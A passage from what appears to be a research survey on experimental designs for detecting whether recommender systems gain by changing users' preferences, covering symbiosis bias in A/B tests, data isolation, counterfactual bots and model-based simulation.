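A platform can't remove a recommendation's influence on real people after showing it, but it can change whether the recommender is rewarded for the later effects of that influence. To do this, it can randomly assign users to either a long-horizon recommender or a myopic one that is otherwise identical. However, platforms commonly train both versions on everyone's data. The myopic version would then learn partly from people whom the long-horizon version had changed, which could shrink the difference between the two versions.

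Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this kind of interference symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, and they found signs of it on a large commercial platform. In some countries, the platform tested an algorithm that promoted recently published content. Countries that kept the old algorithm engaged more with the promoted content during the experiment if what they consumed beforehand had overlapped more with what the test countries consumed.

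The simplest remedy is to update each algorithm only with data from its own users. This stops the algorithms from exchanging data but preserves each one's own feedback loop, which the test should measure. Each algorithm then has less data, however, which may harm one more than the other. Using groups of equal size and leaving the remaining users out of the comparison reduces this problem. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) still considers complete isolation infeasible in many real systems.

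Combining this design with the tests in the table would separate more of the causes. A platform could run four versions of its recommender, long-horizon and myopic, each with and without retraining, and compare how accurately the same outside model forecasts each group's choices. A difference in accuracy between the long-horizon and myopic versions would point to the recommender being credited for later results, and a difference between the retrained and frozen versions would point to users' data being fed back into training. No platform has published such an experiment. The forecasts would also have to be made under the same conditions for every group, for example on a list of items that none of the four recommenders had chosen, because differences in what people saw would otherwise distort the comparison.

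Outside researchers have fewer options, but they can hold tastes fixed. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes automated accounts that first watch the same sequence of videos, which gives each the same history on the platform. The accounts then follow different rules for choosing videos, and the researchers compare how partisan the recommended and watched videos are. Any difference from a real user's path comes from the recommender and the rule rather than earlier tastes. But bots cannot come to like something new, so the method cannot detect a recommender that gains by changing what people like.

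Instead of running the experiment that cuts influence, a platform could fit a model of users to its records, as Carroll and colleagues did, and train the same recommender twice, once with preferences that respond to recommendations and once with preferences that don't. Testing the model's predictions on held-out choices may partly check it, since in their results a wrong assumption about how people choose made those predictions worse. But a model that predicts past choices accurately could still be wrong about how people would respond to a recommender they had never used.

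Some tests could also harm the people involved. Gower-Winter and Krempl give the example of a prediction that determines whether a patient receives palliative or curative care. Assigning the prediction at random could lead to deaths, and the test would need more patients to detect a smaller effect.
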